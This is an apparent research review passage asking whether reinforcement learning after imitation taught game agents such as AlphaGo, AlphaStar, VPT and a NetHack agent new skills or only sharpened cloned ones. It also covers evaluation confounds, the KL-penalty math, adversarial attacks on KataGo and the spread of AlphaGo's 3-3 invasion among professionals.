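If a clone is poorly tuned, any later stage of training will look good, because reinforcement learning may only be fixing flaws that better cloning would have avoided. Small design choices can affect a clone's strength. Halving the width of Mathieu and colleagues' network lowered the clone's win rate against the bot from 83% to 76%, while halving its depth changed almost nothing. Their 90% win rate against the older clone reflects a rating gap, and better cloning accounts for more than half of that gap.

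In AlphaStar the bias may be in the opposite direction. Vinyals and colleagues chose and tuned the parts of the network by how well they worked in supervised learning, which favors the agent trained only by imitation. A network designed for league training might have gained more from reinforcement learning.

A clone may also be weak because it copies average players when the data include better ones. Suppose 80% of the recorded moves in a position come from average players, who choose A, and 20% come from experts, who choose B. The clone plays B 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning may then teach the agent that B wins more often, so that it plays B nearly always. But a clone that takes the player's rating as an input, as in AlphaStar Unplugged, would also play B nearly always when set to the top rating, without learning from wins and losses.

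The result of the game works less well as such an input. Mathieu and colleagues trained a clone with an input showing whether the recorded player had won, then set that input to a win when the clone played. It played no better and seemed to ignore the input. They attribute this to the randomness that opponents add to results and to the method's inability to combine good parts of different games.

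Sampling temperature can also create a gain, as it may have for AlphaGo's policy network. If both agents sample at temperature 1, part of the measured gain may come from reinforcement learning making the agent less random, which lowering the clone's temperature would also do. It would be fairer to tune the temperature separately for each agent, using opponents that don't appear in the final test.

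### Human data and designed rewards in the second stage

AlphaStar, VPT and the best NetHack agents all used a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the policy close to the clone, so their second stage still contained imitation. When training starts from the clone, the penalty can't create a gain by itself, because without rewards it would leave the policy unchanged. It determines which improvements the rewards can produce, and Wołczyk and colleagues warn that it can also hide a gain if the clone is poor.

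When a network starts from random weights, the penalty instead trains it to imitate. Wołczyk and colleagues list two earlier NetHack agents trained this way, which scored 2,090 and 2,809 points. Their own agent, trained without any imitation, scored 776. The set-ups differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but an agent described as trained "from scratch" may have learned a lot from demonstrations.

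AlphaStar's rewards for following human plans are a stronger example of human data being used in the second stage. An agent can earn these rewards by following a human build order well, whether or not it wins, so they are another form of imitation. Training a control agent on these rewards alone would show how much they contributed.

The reinforcement learning reward can also match what the test measures. This matters little in Go and StarCraft II, because the recorded players were trying to win too. In Minecraft, the people in the web videos were doing many different things, while VPT's reinforcement learning stage rewarded the agent for the same items that the researchers then counted. Some of the gain from that stage therefore comes from learning which task to do.

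NetHack has a milder version of this problem. Wołczyk and colleagues rewarded increases in the game's score and also used the score as their main test. They report nine other measures, which mostly agree with it. One exception is progress toward staircases, where the agent with protected weights beat the agent with replayed cloning by 82 to 70, although the first agent's game score was only about half as high. The table of these measures leaves out the clone, so the comparison before and after reinforcement learning relies on the score and a plot of how deep each agent went.

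Hand-shaped rewards, such as VPT's for 15 items, add knowledge from the designers that the clone never received. Designing such rewards takes care. In Wołczyk and colleagues' robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot succeeds, so a robot that earns something at every step could do better by never finishing. The team therefore paid a bonus for success:

bonus = 1.5 × reward at the last step × number of steps remaining

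A robot that finishes after 50 of 200 steps gets a bonus of 225 times its last reward, while stalling for the remaining 150 steps would earn only 150 times that reward. Without the bonus, a poor result might have been due to the reward rather than the learning method. The reward failed in a different way with the phantom crafting tables in Minecraft.

### One training run per agent

Two training runs with the same settings can produce agents of different strength, because the initial weights, the order of the data and the agent's early luck all vary. Researchers call each repeat a seed, after the number that starts the random generator. Playing 1,000 test games measures one trained agent precisely, but it doesn't show how much another run of the same method would differ.

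Mathieu and colleagues had the resources to train only one model per setting and rely on the consistency of their results. VPT's experiments also ran once each. Wołczyk and colleagues used at least 20 seeds for their simulated robot, where runs take far less compute. Even there, the results depended on the number of network layers. Plain fine-tuning carried over little of the robot's earlier skill with two or four layers, but more with three.

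Reporting only a method's best run overstates its strength. If runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of 50 Elo points, the best of five will average about 58 points above the method's mean. A team that trains five agents with reinforcement learning, reports the best, and compares it with a single agent trained by imitation would therefore measure a gain on average even if the two methods were equally good.

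### Opponents that beat each other in a circle

An agent's rating depends on which opponents it plays when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose a fine-tuned agent beats its clone in 80% of games, the clone beats a third program in 80%, and the third program beats the fine-tuned agent in 80%. A direct match would put the fine-tuned agent 241 Elo points above the clone, but rating both agents only on their games against the third program would put it 482 points below.

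AlphaStar's league contained about 3 million cycles in which agent A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time, and which included at least one exploiter. Only about 200 cycles involved main agents alone, so cycles are a smaller problem between generally strong agents than in a pool that includes specialists. How agents compare also depends on the measure used. In Vinyals and colleagues' smaller experiments, agents trained by pure self-play did worst against their own past versions, but they were 246 to 376 Elo points stronger than agents trained only against frozen past players. DipNet's two tests in Diplomacy gave similarly conflicting results.

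### A superhuman rating and a simple weakness

The most extreme example comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play from random weights, much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned from its own moves in those games and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position.

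The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a search setting stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges whether a certain kind of large group of stones is safe. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it against several top programs without a computer's help.

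If Elo were calculated from the match with KataGo alone, the attacker would be rated more than 600 points above KataGo, and an amateur who beats the attacker would be rated higher still. KataGo's superhuman rating correctly describes its average strength against its usual opponents, but it puts no limit on how badly the program can do against an unusual one.

The weakness has been hard to remove. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions like those in the attack, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Its win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the research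 group FAR.AI's website. The developer added more training positions, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at the higher search setting.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. The final network usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network, won 81% of games when the network used 512 search steps. Replacing the network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, didn't remove the weakness either. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the attack also works on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other strong programs.

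Since the type of network doesn't explain the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. An agent that only plays copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They haven't shown this directly, and the newest network they tested is from May 2024, so later versions may hold up better. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that two of the later attacks are the same kind as the original, and doubts that it matters much which variant a particular attacker finds.

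AlphaGo's policy network may have exploited its clone more mildly, but it also improved against Pachi, which suggests that exploitation doesn't explain the whole gain. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. attacked self-taught programs, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning makes a clone easier or harder to exploit.

### What changed in each comparison

The table lists what each main comparison held fixed and what changed besides the learning rule.

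| Comparison | Held fixed | Also changed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo: clone against self-play network, no search | Network, inputs, starting weights | 1.28 million new games, practice against the clone's descendants, possibly less random play |
| AlphaStar: Supervised against Final, on the ladder | Network design, interface, ladder | 44 days of new games on far more hardware, KL penalty, plan rewards, method of calculating the rating |
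| AlphaStar Unplugged: fine-tuned clone against offline actor-critic | Recorded games, network design, number of training frames, opponents | Choice of games in the last stage, the clone each started from |
| VPT: early-game clone against diamond agent | Starting weights, controls | About 1.3 million new episodes, rewards that match the test, KL penalty |
| NetHack: clone against kickstarted agent | Starting weights, character | New games, reward that matches the test, KL penalty, source of the test result |

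The last entry for NetHack refers to the clone's score, which Wołczyk and colleagues took from the earlier study that trained the clone. Their own agent's score has a margin of error of 672 points, but the clone's is given without one. A different test set-up could change the clone's score somewhat, but probably not by a factor of two.

The AlphaGo comparison is the cleanest in the table among those with new games, and the one for the mahjong program Suphx is about as clean.

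### A clean comparison

A clean test of the learning rule would give two groups of agents the same network design, the same recordings and the same amount of computation, counting both running the game and updating the weights. One group would use all its computation on imitation, with every improvement known to help, such as player ratings as input, a final round of training on the best games and a tuned temperature. The other would split its computation between imitation and reinforcement learning. Researchers would try the same number of settings for each group, so that neither had more chances of a lucky result. They would then retrain the best agent from each group from several new seeds and compare them.

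Comparisons that use more seeds can detect smaller gains. If Elo varies between runs with a standard deviation of 50 points, the difference between one run of each method has a standard error of about 71 points, so a 100-point gain would be weak evidence. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to about 32 points, and the same gain would be hard to attribute to chance.

The agents would need several tests, because a single measure can favor one method. They should play each other, a broad pool of unrelated opponents and, where possible, people. The researchers could also train an attacker against each agent, with the same budget for each, to see whether reinforcement learning had added or removed weaknesses. In games without opponents, they could instead test the agents on tasks that the reward didn't cover.

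AlphaStar Unplugged comes nearest to this design. Its fine-tuned clone and its offline actor-critic agent had the same recordings, the same network design and 11 billion training frames each. Mathieu and colleagues also used three measures, the third being an agent's lowest win rate against any of the reference agents. (Their formula subtracts this from one, but the published values only make sense as the win rate itself.)

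| Agent | Elo | Lowest win rate | Win rate against the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero with search | 1,578 | 50% | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 43% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned cloning | 1,485 | 36% | 95% |

MuZero with search does no better than the fine-tuned clone against the bot, but it beats the clone on the other two measures. Offline actor-critic beats the clone on all three.

Besides relying on single runs, the study departs from the clean design in two ways. Its clones weren't the strongest possible, since the transformer version did better with longer training and AlphaStar's older race-specific clone was about as strong as the actor-critic agent. The actor-critic agent also started from a clone trained to predict the winner as well as the next action, rather than from the plain clone. MuZero without search, which trained on the same two tasks, was 45 points stronger than the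 plain clone, and Mathieu and colleagues attribute such gains partly to learning the second task. Some of the actor-critic agent's 63-point lead over the fine-tuned clone may therefore come from a better starting point.

### Are the extra games an unfair advantage?

AlphaStar Unplugged gets a clean comparison by not letting agents train on new games. This also removes reinforcement learning's main advantage over imitating old recordings, the ability to learn by playing, so the comparison may understate how much reinforcement learning can improve an agent.

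Comparing agents trained with equal computing power can be misleading for a similar reason. Once Mathieu and colleagues' standard clone had stopped improving, neither more training nor more recordings of the same kind would have helped it much. If reinforcement learning can use extra computing power to get stronger and cloning can't, that is a real advantage, and a test that gives both the same small amount would hide it.

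Whether new games count as a confound therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. A comparison meant to find the strongest agent for a given budget should allow new games and count them against that budget, while one meant to test whether learning from results beats learning from actions should hold the games fixed. The weak clone, the mismatched temperature and the single lucky run distort both comparisons.

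Imitation can also use new experience if an expert is available to show what it would have done, as in Ross and colleagues' kart experiments. This would be fairly easy to try in NetHack, because AutoAscend is a program that researchers can run as often as they like. An agent trained to copy the moves AutoAscend would make in the agent's own games would get new experience without learning from any reward. Comparing it with the kickstarted agent over the same number of steps would show how much of the doubled score came from the new games and how much from the reward.

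## How can a new skill be told apart from a sharper old one?

Even a well-controlled comparison only measures how much stronger reinforcement learning made an agent. To tell whether a skill is new or an improvement on an old one, researchers also need to find out what the clone can do.

### What the best penalized policy looks like

At first sight, the mathematics of the KL penalty settles the question in favor of sharpening. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out the argument for language models, but it holds for other policies too. Training maximizes

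average reward − β × sum over behaviors of new × log(new / old)

Here "old" is the clone's probability of a behavior, "new" is its probability after reinforcement learning, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one behavior to another can't raise the total. This requires reward − β × log(new / old) to have the same value for every behavior, which gives

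new ∝ old × exp(reward / β)

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the clone's policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. A behavior with an old probability of 0 stays at 0, however large its reward.

Suppose the clone does something useful in one game out of 1,000, earning a reward of 1 in that game and 0 in the others. With β = 0.1, the useful behavior's weight is multiplied by exp(10), about 22,026, which gives 0.001 × 22,026 = 22.0. Everything else keeps its weight of 0.999. After rescaling, the useful behavior has a probability of 22.0/23.0, or about 96%.

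The outcome is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.2 the same behavior reaches only 13%, so halving β to 0.1 takes the agent from seldom doing it to nearly always doing it. Li and Liu point out that such changes can seem sudden even though the policy is only doing more of something it already did. With β = 0.1, a behavior that the clone produces once in a billion games would still appear in only about one in 45,000.

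The formula is exact for a single decision, or for a whole sequence that the agent alone determines, as when a language model writes an answer. In most games, the opponent and chance also affect what happens, and the policy can't reweight the opponent's moves or chance events.

The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues averaged log(old / new) over the clone's choices. This penalizes a policy heavily for dropping something the clone does, but barely for adding something the clone never does. In the example above, the best policy under this penalty produces the useful behavior in 90% of games, and would even if the clone never produced it. So some KL penalties leave room for new behavior, at least in theory.

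An agent can only reinforce what it happens to do during training, which in practice is a tighter limit than the one the formula sets. A behavior with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never occur in VPT's 1.3 million episodes.

### Accessible support

A neural network policy normally gives every available action some probability, because its last step turns scores into probabilities with an exponential, which is never zero. If a nonzero probability were enough to show that the clone can do something, every sequence of legal actions would count as an old skill. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero's random starting network could already play superhuman Go, even though, with about 250 legal moves per turn, it gave any particular series of 75 moves a probability of roughly one in 10^180.

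Li and Liu replace this test with accessible support, the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce within limited budgets for sampling, search and training. They call a gain within that set capability elicitation and a gain that enlarges it capability creation. These correspond closely to sharpening an old skill and learning a new one. The table adds examples from games to the four regimes they describe.

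| Regime | The behavior before reinforcement learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common | VPT's early-game clone collecting logs |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but appears with enough attempts | The NetHack clone leaving the first level |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Depends on a run of unlikely steps that ordinary play almost never completes | VPT's agent making an iron pickaxe |
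| Unsupported | Impossible for the policy | VPT typing "furnace" into the recipe book's search bar |

Baker and colleagues left free typing out of VPT's controls. The agent can press only the few letter keys that are also game shortcuts, so no reward could teach it to type a full item name.

Li and Liu count the first two regimes as elicitation and crossing a barrier as creation. In their view, crossing a barrier takes more than a reward for the final result. Something has to change how the agent produces its attempts, such as search, outside tools or rewards for intermediate steps. VPT's item rewards fit that description well. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and they say there is no single agreed way to measure accessible support.

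Whether a behavior is rare or inaccessible depends on how many games are played. A researcher who watches 100 games will probably miss a behavior that appears once in 10,000 games, but a training run of a million games should include it about 100 times. When judging what reinforcement learning taught, it is sensible to use the number of games in the training run. If the imitation-trained clone would have produced the behavior several times in that many games, reinforcement learning had an existing behavior to sharpen.

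### Twelve old steps in a row

Suppose a task has twelve steps and the clone gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the whole task about 0.22% of the time (0.6^12). If reinforcement learning raises each step to 95%, the agent completes the task 54% of the time. The task then succeeds about 250 times as often, although each step is less than twice as reliable as before.

This is still sharpening, because the clone would almost certainly succeed at least once in a few thousand attempts. If the task had 40 steps instead of 12, the same improvement at each step would raise the success rate from one in 750 million to 13%, and completing the task would count as a new skill. The label would change only because the task is longer. Anyone judging an agent therefore has to specify whether the judgment concerns whole games or individual steps.

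Multiplying the step rates assumes that the clone always attempts the right step next and starts each step in as good a position as it would in a separate test. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a case where such an assumption fails. Three small language models learned two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. Each model did either operation alone almost perfectly. But the models failed all 9,600 attempts to carry out two to four operations in a row, although the step rates predict success nearly every time.

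Reinforcement learning on complete answers didn't help two of the three models. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose from 0% to an average of 48%. Qu then found that before training, the model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so it had a few successes to reinforce. After Qu first showed the models 100 worked examples of complete sequences, all three improved a lot under the same reinforcement learning, one of them from 6% to 45%.

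These models lacked the skill of linking the steps. Whether a completed chain shows a new skill therefore depends on how the clone's success rate on the whole task compares with the product of its success rates on the steps. If the two agree, the clone lacks only reliability, and the large gain comes from multiplying the improvements in each step. If the whole-task rate is far lower, the clone lacks something that connects the steps, such as choosing what to do next or saving materials for later, and an agent that acquires it has learned a new skill. Game clones are less likely than Qu's models to fail so completely, since most of them learn from recordings of complete games, which show the steps in order.

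### Testing the clone itself

Best-of-N sampling gives the clone N attempts and counts a success if any of them works. A behavior with a probability of 0.001 per attempt appears at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time, and in 3,000 attempts 95% of the time. A single genuine success shows that the clone can produce the behavior, while N failures in a row show only that its success rate is probably below 3/N.

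The result also depends on which problems researchers test. Gemma's rare successes were on training problems, and 64 attempts at each of 150 other problems had produced none. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), another language-model experiment, found about as clear a sign of a new skill as this test can give. The model trained by reinforcement learning reliably solved the hardest problems within 16 attempts, while the original model solved none of them even with far more.

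Best-of-N works well for tasks with a definite result, such as making an iron pickaxe, as long as the success is real. In Minecraft, a careless check would count phantom crafting as success. Best-of-N is much less useful for wins against an opponent. AlphaGo's clone won up to a fifth of its games against the RL network, but those wins don't show whether the RL network plays good moves that the clone would almost never choose.

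Lowering the clone's temperature makes its play less random without using any information about which actions win. This is equivalent to applying the reweighting formula with the clone's own log-probability as the reward, and a temperature of 0.8 corresponds to β = 4. If the clone at its best temperature matches the agent, reinforcement learning probably did little more than make the agent less random.

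If lowering the clone's temperature doesn't reproduce the full gain from reinforcement learning, the rest of the gain could still be sharpening. In a position where the clone plays A 70% of the time and B 30%, a temperature of 0.8 changes the split to 74–26, which makes play worse if B wins more often. Reinforcement learning could shift play toward B instead, but that would still be sharpening because the clone already plays B.

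Starting the clone from late states shows whether it has a skill, even if it rarely gets far enough to use it. Wołczyk and colleagues checked this approach in Montezuma's Revenge with a policy they had trained only on Room 7 and later rooms, so they knew it could already play those rooms. Plain fine-tuning from the first room sharply reduced the agent's success when it started in Room 7. Its success began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room in ordinary play again, but never returned to the original level. Agents trained with replayed cloning or protected weights kept the skill throughout.

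In NetHack, the clone's Sokoban skill almost never showed in ordinary play. The agent with replayed cloning scored 0.00 on the Sokoban measure over 1,000 full games, even though it still solved the puzzles when Wołczyk and colleagues started it at the entrance to Sokoban.

Qu suggests a finer version, the handoff curve. Researchers give the model progressively more of the first steps of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the rest. Qu thinks a large rise may mean the model has trouble linking steps. But some rise is inevitable because fewer steps remain. In the twelve-step example, a clone that starts after step six succeeds 4.7% of the time instead of 0.2%, even if it has no trouble linking steps. The curve is therefore informative only when compared with the product of the remaining steps' success rates.

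Starting a test late in the game can make an imitation-trained agent look more skilled than it is, as starting from AutoAscend's saves may have done, but an unfamiliar starting point can also hide a skill. Some of Qu's models had practiced one of the two operations only inside complete sequences. They used it correctly in some full solutions but almost always failed when asked to do it alone.

### Searching the data and measuring surprise

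If a behavior appears often in the recorded games, an agent could have learned it by imitation. The behavior is easy to search for in StarCraft II, where Blizzard's replay packs contain about 20 million games, and harder to find in web videos that don't record the player's actions. But a clone may fail to learn a behavior that is in its data. Contractors playing Minecraft made about 5.4 crafting tables an hour, so 1,000 hours of such play would contain over 5,000 tables. Baker and colleagues found that their clones began to make tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of recordings.

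A behavior missing from the data isn't necessarily new, because the clone may combine things it has seen or choose correctly in a situation that no recording covers. Searching the data therefore shows where a skill could have come from, but researchers also have to test the clone.

Researchers can also record the RL agent's games and compute the probability the clone gives to each action the agent took. One useful move with a probability of one in a million is good evidence of something new. A long series of moves with probabilities around 0.3 is not good evidence, even though the whole series is extremely improbable, because the clone's own games are improbable in the same way. If the clone gives each of its 75 moves a probability of 0.5, any one game has a probability of about one in 10^22. The fair comparison is therefore between the agent's actions and the clone's, move by move.

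Wołczyk and colleagues ran this measurement in reverse on their simulated robot, recording how probable the original policy's correct actions were under the fine-tuned policy. After 500,000 steps, plain fine-tuning had lowered those probabilities on all the recorded attempts. The robot later relearned the task in a different way, so the probabilities didn't return to their old values. Judging by success rates alone, the robot would have seemed to lose its old skill and then regain it.

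An action that a good clone of human play would rarely choose counts as a new skill only if it improves the result. Bad moves are rare under a good clone too, and an agent can drift into odd habits that neither help nor hurt. Researchers can test an action by, for example, playing out many games from that point with and without it and comparing the win rates.

Transfer to other tasks shows how broad a gain is. An agent that has improved at Minecraft in general should also do better at tasks its reward didn't cover, but the VPT diamond agent didn't in Cai and colleagues' comparison. A narrow skill can still be new, and an agent can improve broadly by using the skills it learned from imitation more reliably. Qu expects poor transfer when a model succeeds through a shortcut, so transfer tests are better for detecting shortcuts than for proving that a skill is new.

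### Verdicts for the four agents

Researchers have run few of these tests on the best-known agents. The table lists the published results that come closest.

| Test | AlphaGo's policy network | AlphaStar | VPT | NetHack agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling of the clone | None | None | 2,500 ordinary games, not designed for this | Ordinary games, not designed for this |
| Lower temperature | None | Later clones only | None | None |
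| Late starts | None | None | None | Level 4 and Sokoban |
| Search of the data | None | None | Smelting is in the videos | None |
| Improbability under the clone | None | None | None | None, only the reverse test on a robot |
| Transfer | Games against Pachi | Games against people | 30 other tasks | None |

In NetHack, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened skills the clone already had. This conclusion deserves the most confidence because it is the only one that late-start tests support. The main doubt is whether the agent also learned to do something on the deeper levels that the clone couldn't. Researchers following up on Wołczyk and colleagues could test this by starting both agents from states that the clone reached by itself, and could also check whether the gain carries over to characters other than the Human Monk.

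I have high confidence that making iron and diamond tools is a new skill for VPT when judged over whole games, because the early-game clone never progressed beyond the crafting table. For the individual steps involved, reinforcement learning probably sharpened skills the clone already had, but my confidence is low because nobody knows whether the clone could smelt.

Smelting would be easy to test. Baker and colleagues released their trained models and their version of Minecraft, so other researchers could place the early-game clone beside a furnace with ore and fuel and give it a minute to smelt. If it failed all 30,000 attempts, or about 500 hours of play, its success rate would probably be below one in 10,000. Researchers could test the other steps the same way, then multiply the rates and compare the result with the clone's success rate on the full sequence to see whether it had trouble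 linking the steps.

We can be fairly confident that AlphaStar's level of play was new. The clone would almost never beat the final agent, and less random play doesn't explain the gap. Mathieu and colleagues' fine-tuned clone, which seems to have played at a temperature of 0.8, is still rated about 1,480 Elo points below AlphaStar Final. It is much less clear whether the final agent made any individual decision that the clone would practically never make. The KL penalty and the rewards for following human plans suggest, with low confidence, that training sharpened existing skills.

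Two tests would help show whether AlphaStar learned new skills or sharpened old ones. Researchers could search the public replays for the final agent's openings and army mixes, and they could measure how likely the clone, trained on human play, was to choose the agent's ladder actions. The second test needs the clone's weights, but a newer clone trained with Mathieu and colleagues' published code could stand in. If strong human players often made the agent's most surprising decisions, imitating better data might have been enough to teach them.

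Reinforcement learning probably sharpened AlphaGo's policy network rather than teaching it many new moves (moderate confidence). The network had a single day of self-play, and it guided the search less well than its clone did. Its improvement against Pachi is weak evidence either way, because making fewer mistakes would also win more games. Besides running the missing match against a less random clone, researchers could collect the positions where the RL network's favorite move had a probability below one in 1,000 under the clone, and have a much stronger modern program evaluate those moves. Go is well suited to this test because today's programs can distinguish good surprising moves from bad ones far more reliably than either network could.

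## Did reinforcement learning find Go moves that humans did not know?

A skill can be new to a cloned network but routine for people, as making an iron pickaxe was in Minecraft. A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning found moves that strong human players never made, or that they believed were bad. Go is a good game for testing this claim because professionals have recorded their games for decades and have firm opinions about which openings are sound.

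### Move 37

The most famous candidate is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players usually contest the sides on the third and fourth lines, because a stone on the fifth lets the opponent take solid territory underneath it. AlphaGo won the game and won the match 4–1.

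Accounts of the move nearly always mention odds of one in 10,000. Just after the match, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave that figure on Google's blog as the chance of a human playing the move, "based on our data". An account on the blog quest2realai (2016) describes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, reviewing the program's calculations in the control room after the game. In an exhibition by Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo had beaten in October 2015, also attributes the figure to AlphaGo's calculations.

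The number is almost certainly the probability that AlphaGo's policy network, trained to imitate people, gave to the move, rather than a count from human games. If this network learned from the same kind of games as the 2015 version, it imitated strong players on an online server, who were not necessarily professionals. The exact position had surely never come up in the training games, so the network was estimating from similar positions.

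A probability of one in 10,000 is less extraordinary than it sounds. About 325 points were empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked that one about 30 times as often. But nearly all legal moves in any position are bad, and a good clone of human play gives them tiny probabilities. If 300 of the 325 moves each had a probability of one in 10,000, people would play one of them in 3% of such positions, or about twice in a game. A move this improbable is remarkable only if it is also strong. Hassabis gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won, so the figure doesn't show that a human couldn't have found AlphaGo's move.

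By the definition used so far, move 37 wasn't new even to the clone, which would have played it about once in 10,000 visits to the position. But the clone had no way to identify this unlikely move as better than the likely ones.

### Search or training?

AlphaGo's search supplied that judgment by following the move with the highest Q + u, the average result so far plus a bonus. The fuller formula for the bonus, as Silver and colleagues give it in the AlphaGo Zero paper, is

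u = c × P × √(total simulations) / (1 + N)

where c is a constant and, as before, P is the network's probability for the move and N the number of tries. Take c = 5 for illustration. After 10,000 simulations, an untried move with P = 0.0001 has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05. A favorite with P = 0.4 that has already received 8,000 simulations has a bonus of only 0.025. The search will therefore soon try the unlikely move, provided that its starting estimate of Q isn't much lower than the favorite's.

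After the search first tries an unlikely move, the simulation results matter more than the probability the network gave it. If the move turns out to be worth 0.05 more than the favorite, on a scale from −1 to 1, the search keeps returning to it. The move needs roughly 8,000 further simulations to overtake the favorite as the most-tried move, which is the one AlphaGo plays. A program with little time to search would have played the favorite. Bailey similarly argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high estimated value (Q) to overcome such a low initial probability (P).

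Self-play training affected the choice through Q, because part of Q came from a value network trained on the full program's own games. A fair summary is that imitation made the move look unlikely, search explored it anyway, and the value network probably helped the program choose it. How much each contributed is unknown. Someone with the original networks could estimate this by rerunning the search on that position with rollouts alone, and then with a value network trained only on human games.

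### What AlphaGo Zero rediscovered

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of Go theory without learning from human games. Silver and colleagues describe its play at several points in a three-day training run.

| Hours of training | Play against itself |
|---|---|
| 3 | Greedy capturing of stones, much like a human beginner |
| 10 | Its most frequent corner sequence starts with a weak move |
| 19 | The basics of keeping groups alive, influence and territory |
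| 47 | Its most frequent corner sequence is the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play |
| 70 | Balanced games with several fights at once; one ended in a half-point win |

During training, AlphaGo Zero played five joseki that are common among professionals. A joseki is a standard corner sequence that players regard as fair to both sides. The program later came to prefer variations that Silver and colleagues say were previously unknown.

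AlphaGo Zero learned some Go concepts in a different order from humans. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board and every move is forced, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. A plausible reason is that a ladder may take dozens of moves to play out, which is far ahead for a search of 1,600 simulations to look, while a person can follow the zigzag by eye.

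Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the program accumulated "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days and also discovered new knowledge. The claim about human knowledge has good support. The larger, stronger network from the 40-day run predicted the professional's move in 51.3% of positions, up from 49.0% for the three-day network, which suggests that most of what professionals had worked out was right. The claim about new knowledge is easier to judge in the corners of the board, where players had settled opinions that a program could contradict.

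### The early 3-3 invasion

Players often open by placing a stone on a star point, the fourth line from both edges. The opponent can invade underneath it, at the point on the third line from both edges. The invader gets the corner, and the other player gets a wall of stones facing the center, which is useful for the rest of the game. Professionals knew this exchange well and thought it was terrible for the invader in the opening. According to *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (Lin, 2017), the invasion made sense only when the ordinary approaches from both sides were poor, for instance because the star-point player already had supporting stones on each side.

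Master, the version of AlphaGo that beat top professionals 60–0 in online games around the start of 2017, began to invade early under a lone star-point stone. Lin cites two games, with invasions at moves 19 and 29, and says that AlphaGo was the first to do this, apart from beginners. He doesn't say how he checked, and an amateur may well have tried it in one of the millions of past games. But the claim that strong players rejected the move is well supported. Baker and Fan (2017) also write in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that players had long considered the sequence unsuitable for the opening.

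AlphaGo also changed the sequence that follows the corner invasion. The textbook version ends with two exchanges that secure the corner but strengthen the opponent's wall, and players made them automatically. AlphaGo left them out, which made its corner a little less safe but kept the wall weaker, and it could still play the exchanges later if needed. Every move in its sequence was already familiar, but AlphaGo found that stopping early made the invasion good much sooner in the game.

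AlphaGo invaded early more often as it improved. Michael Redmond, a professional player quoted by the American Go Association, counted early invasions in two of the 60 Master games and about 40 in a later series of 50 games. AlphaGo played both sides in the later series, so the rate rose roughly twelvefold, from about 0.03 to 0.4 per player per game.

Professionals took up the 3-3 invasion within months. Yu Zhiying and Park Yeonghun played a game with it in March 2017. In late April, Li Zhe invaded at move 7 and convinced other professionals of a new explanation, that the invasion takes away the star-point stone's base and leaves the wall open to attack. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, used it in almost every official game for a while, once as early as move 6. Lin regards Li's contribution as a human development of AlphaGo's idea, which seems right, since AlphaGo played the move but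 could not explain it. By 2021, both professionals and amateurs were studying and playing it, according to Resigning in Sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021).

AlphaGo Zero also arrived at the 3-3 invasion, without any human games, and then moved on to a new variation. This is better evidence for the move than its adoption by professionals, who may have been copying a famous winner. The two programs shared a learning algorithm and network design, so they aren't fully independent, but only one of them started from human games.

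### Professional play after AlphaGo

One corner sequence doesn't show how much human play changed overall. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, the self-taught Go program described earlier, evaluate every position with 10,000 simulations, and gave each human move a score:

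quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

A player's move scores 96 if it would win 48% of the time and KataGo's choice would win 52%. Players' scores were nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17, when AlphaGo won its match and other strong programs became available.

The study measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves so far different from every earlier game in the database. Over the decades this move tended to come later because the database grew, but after 2016 it came much earlier.

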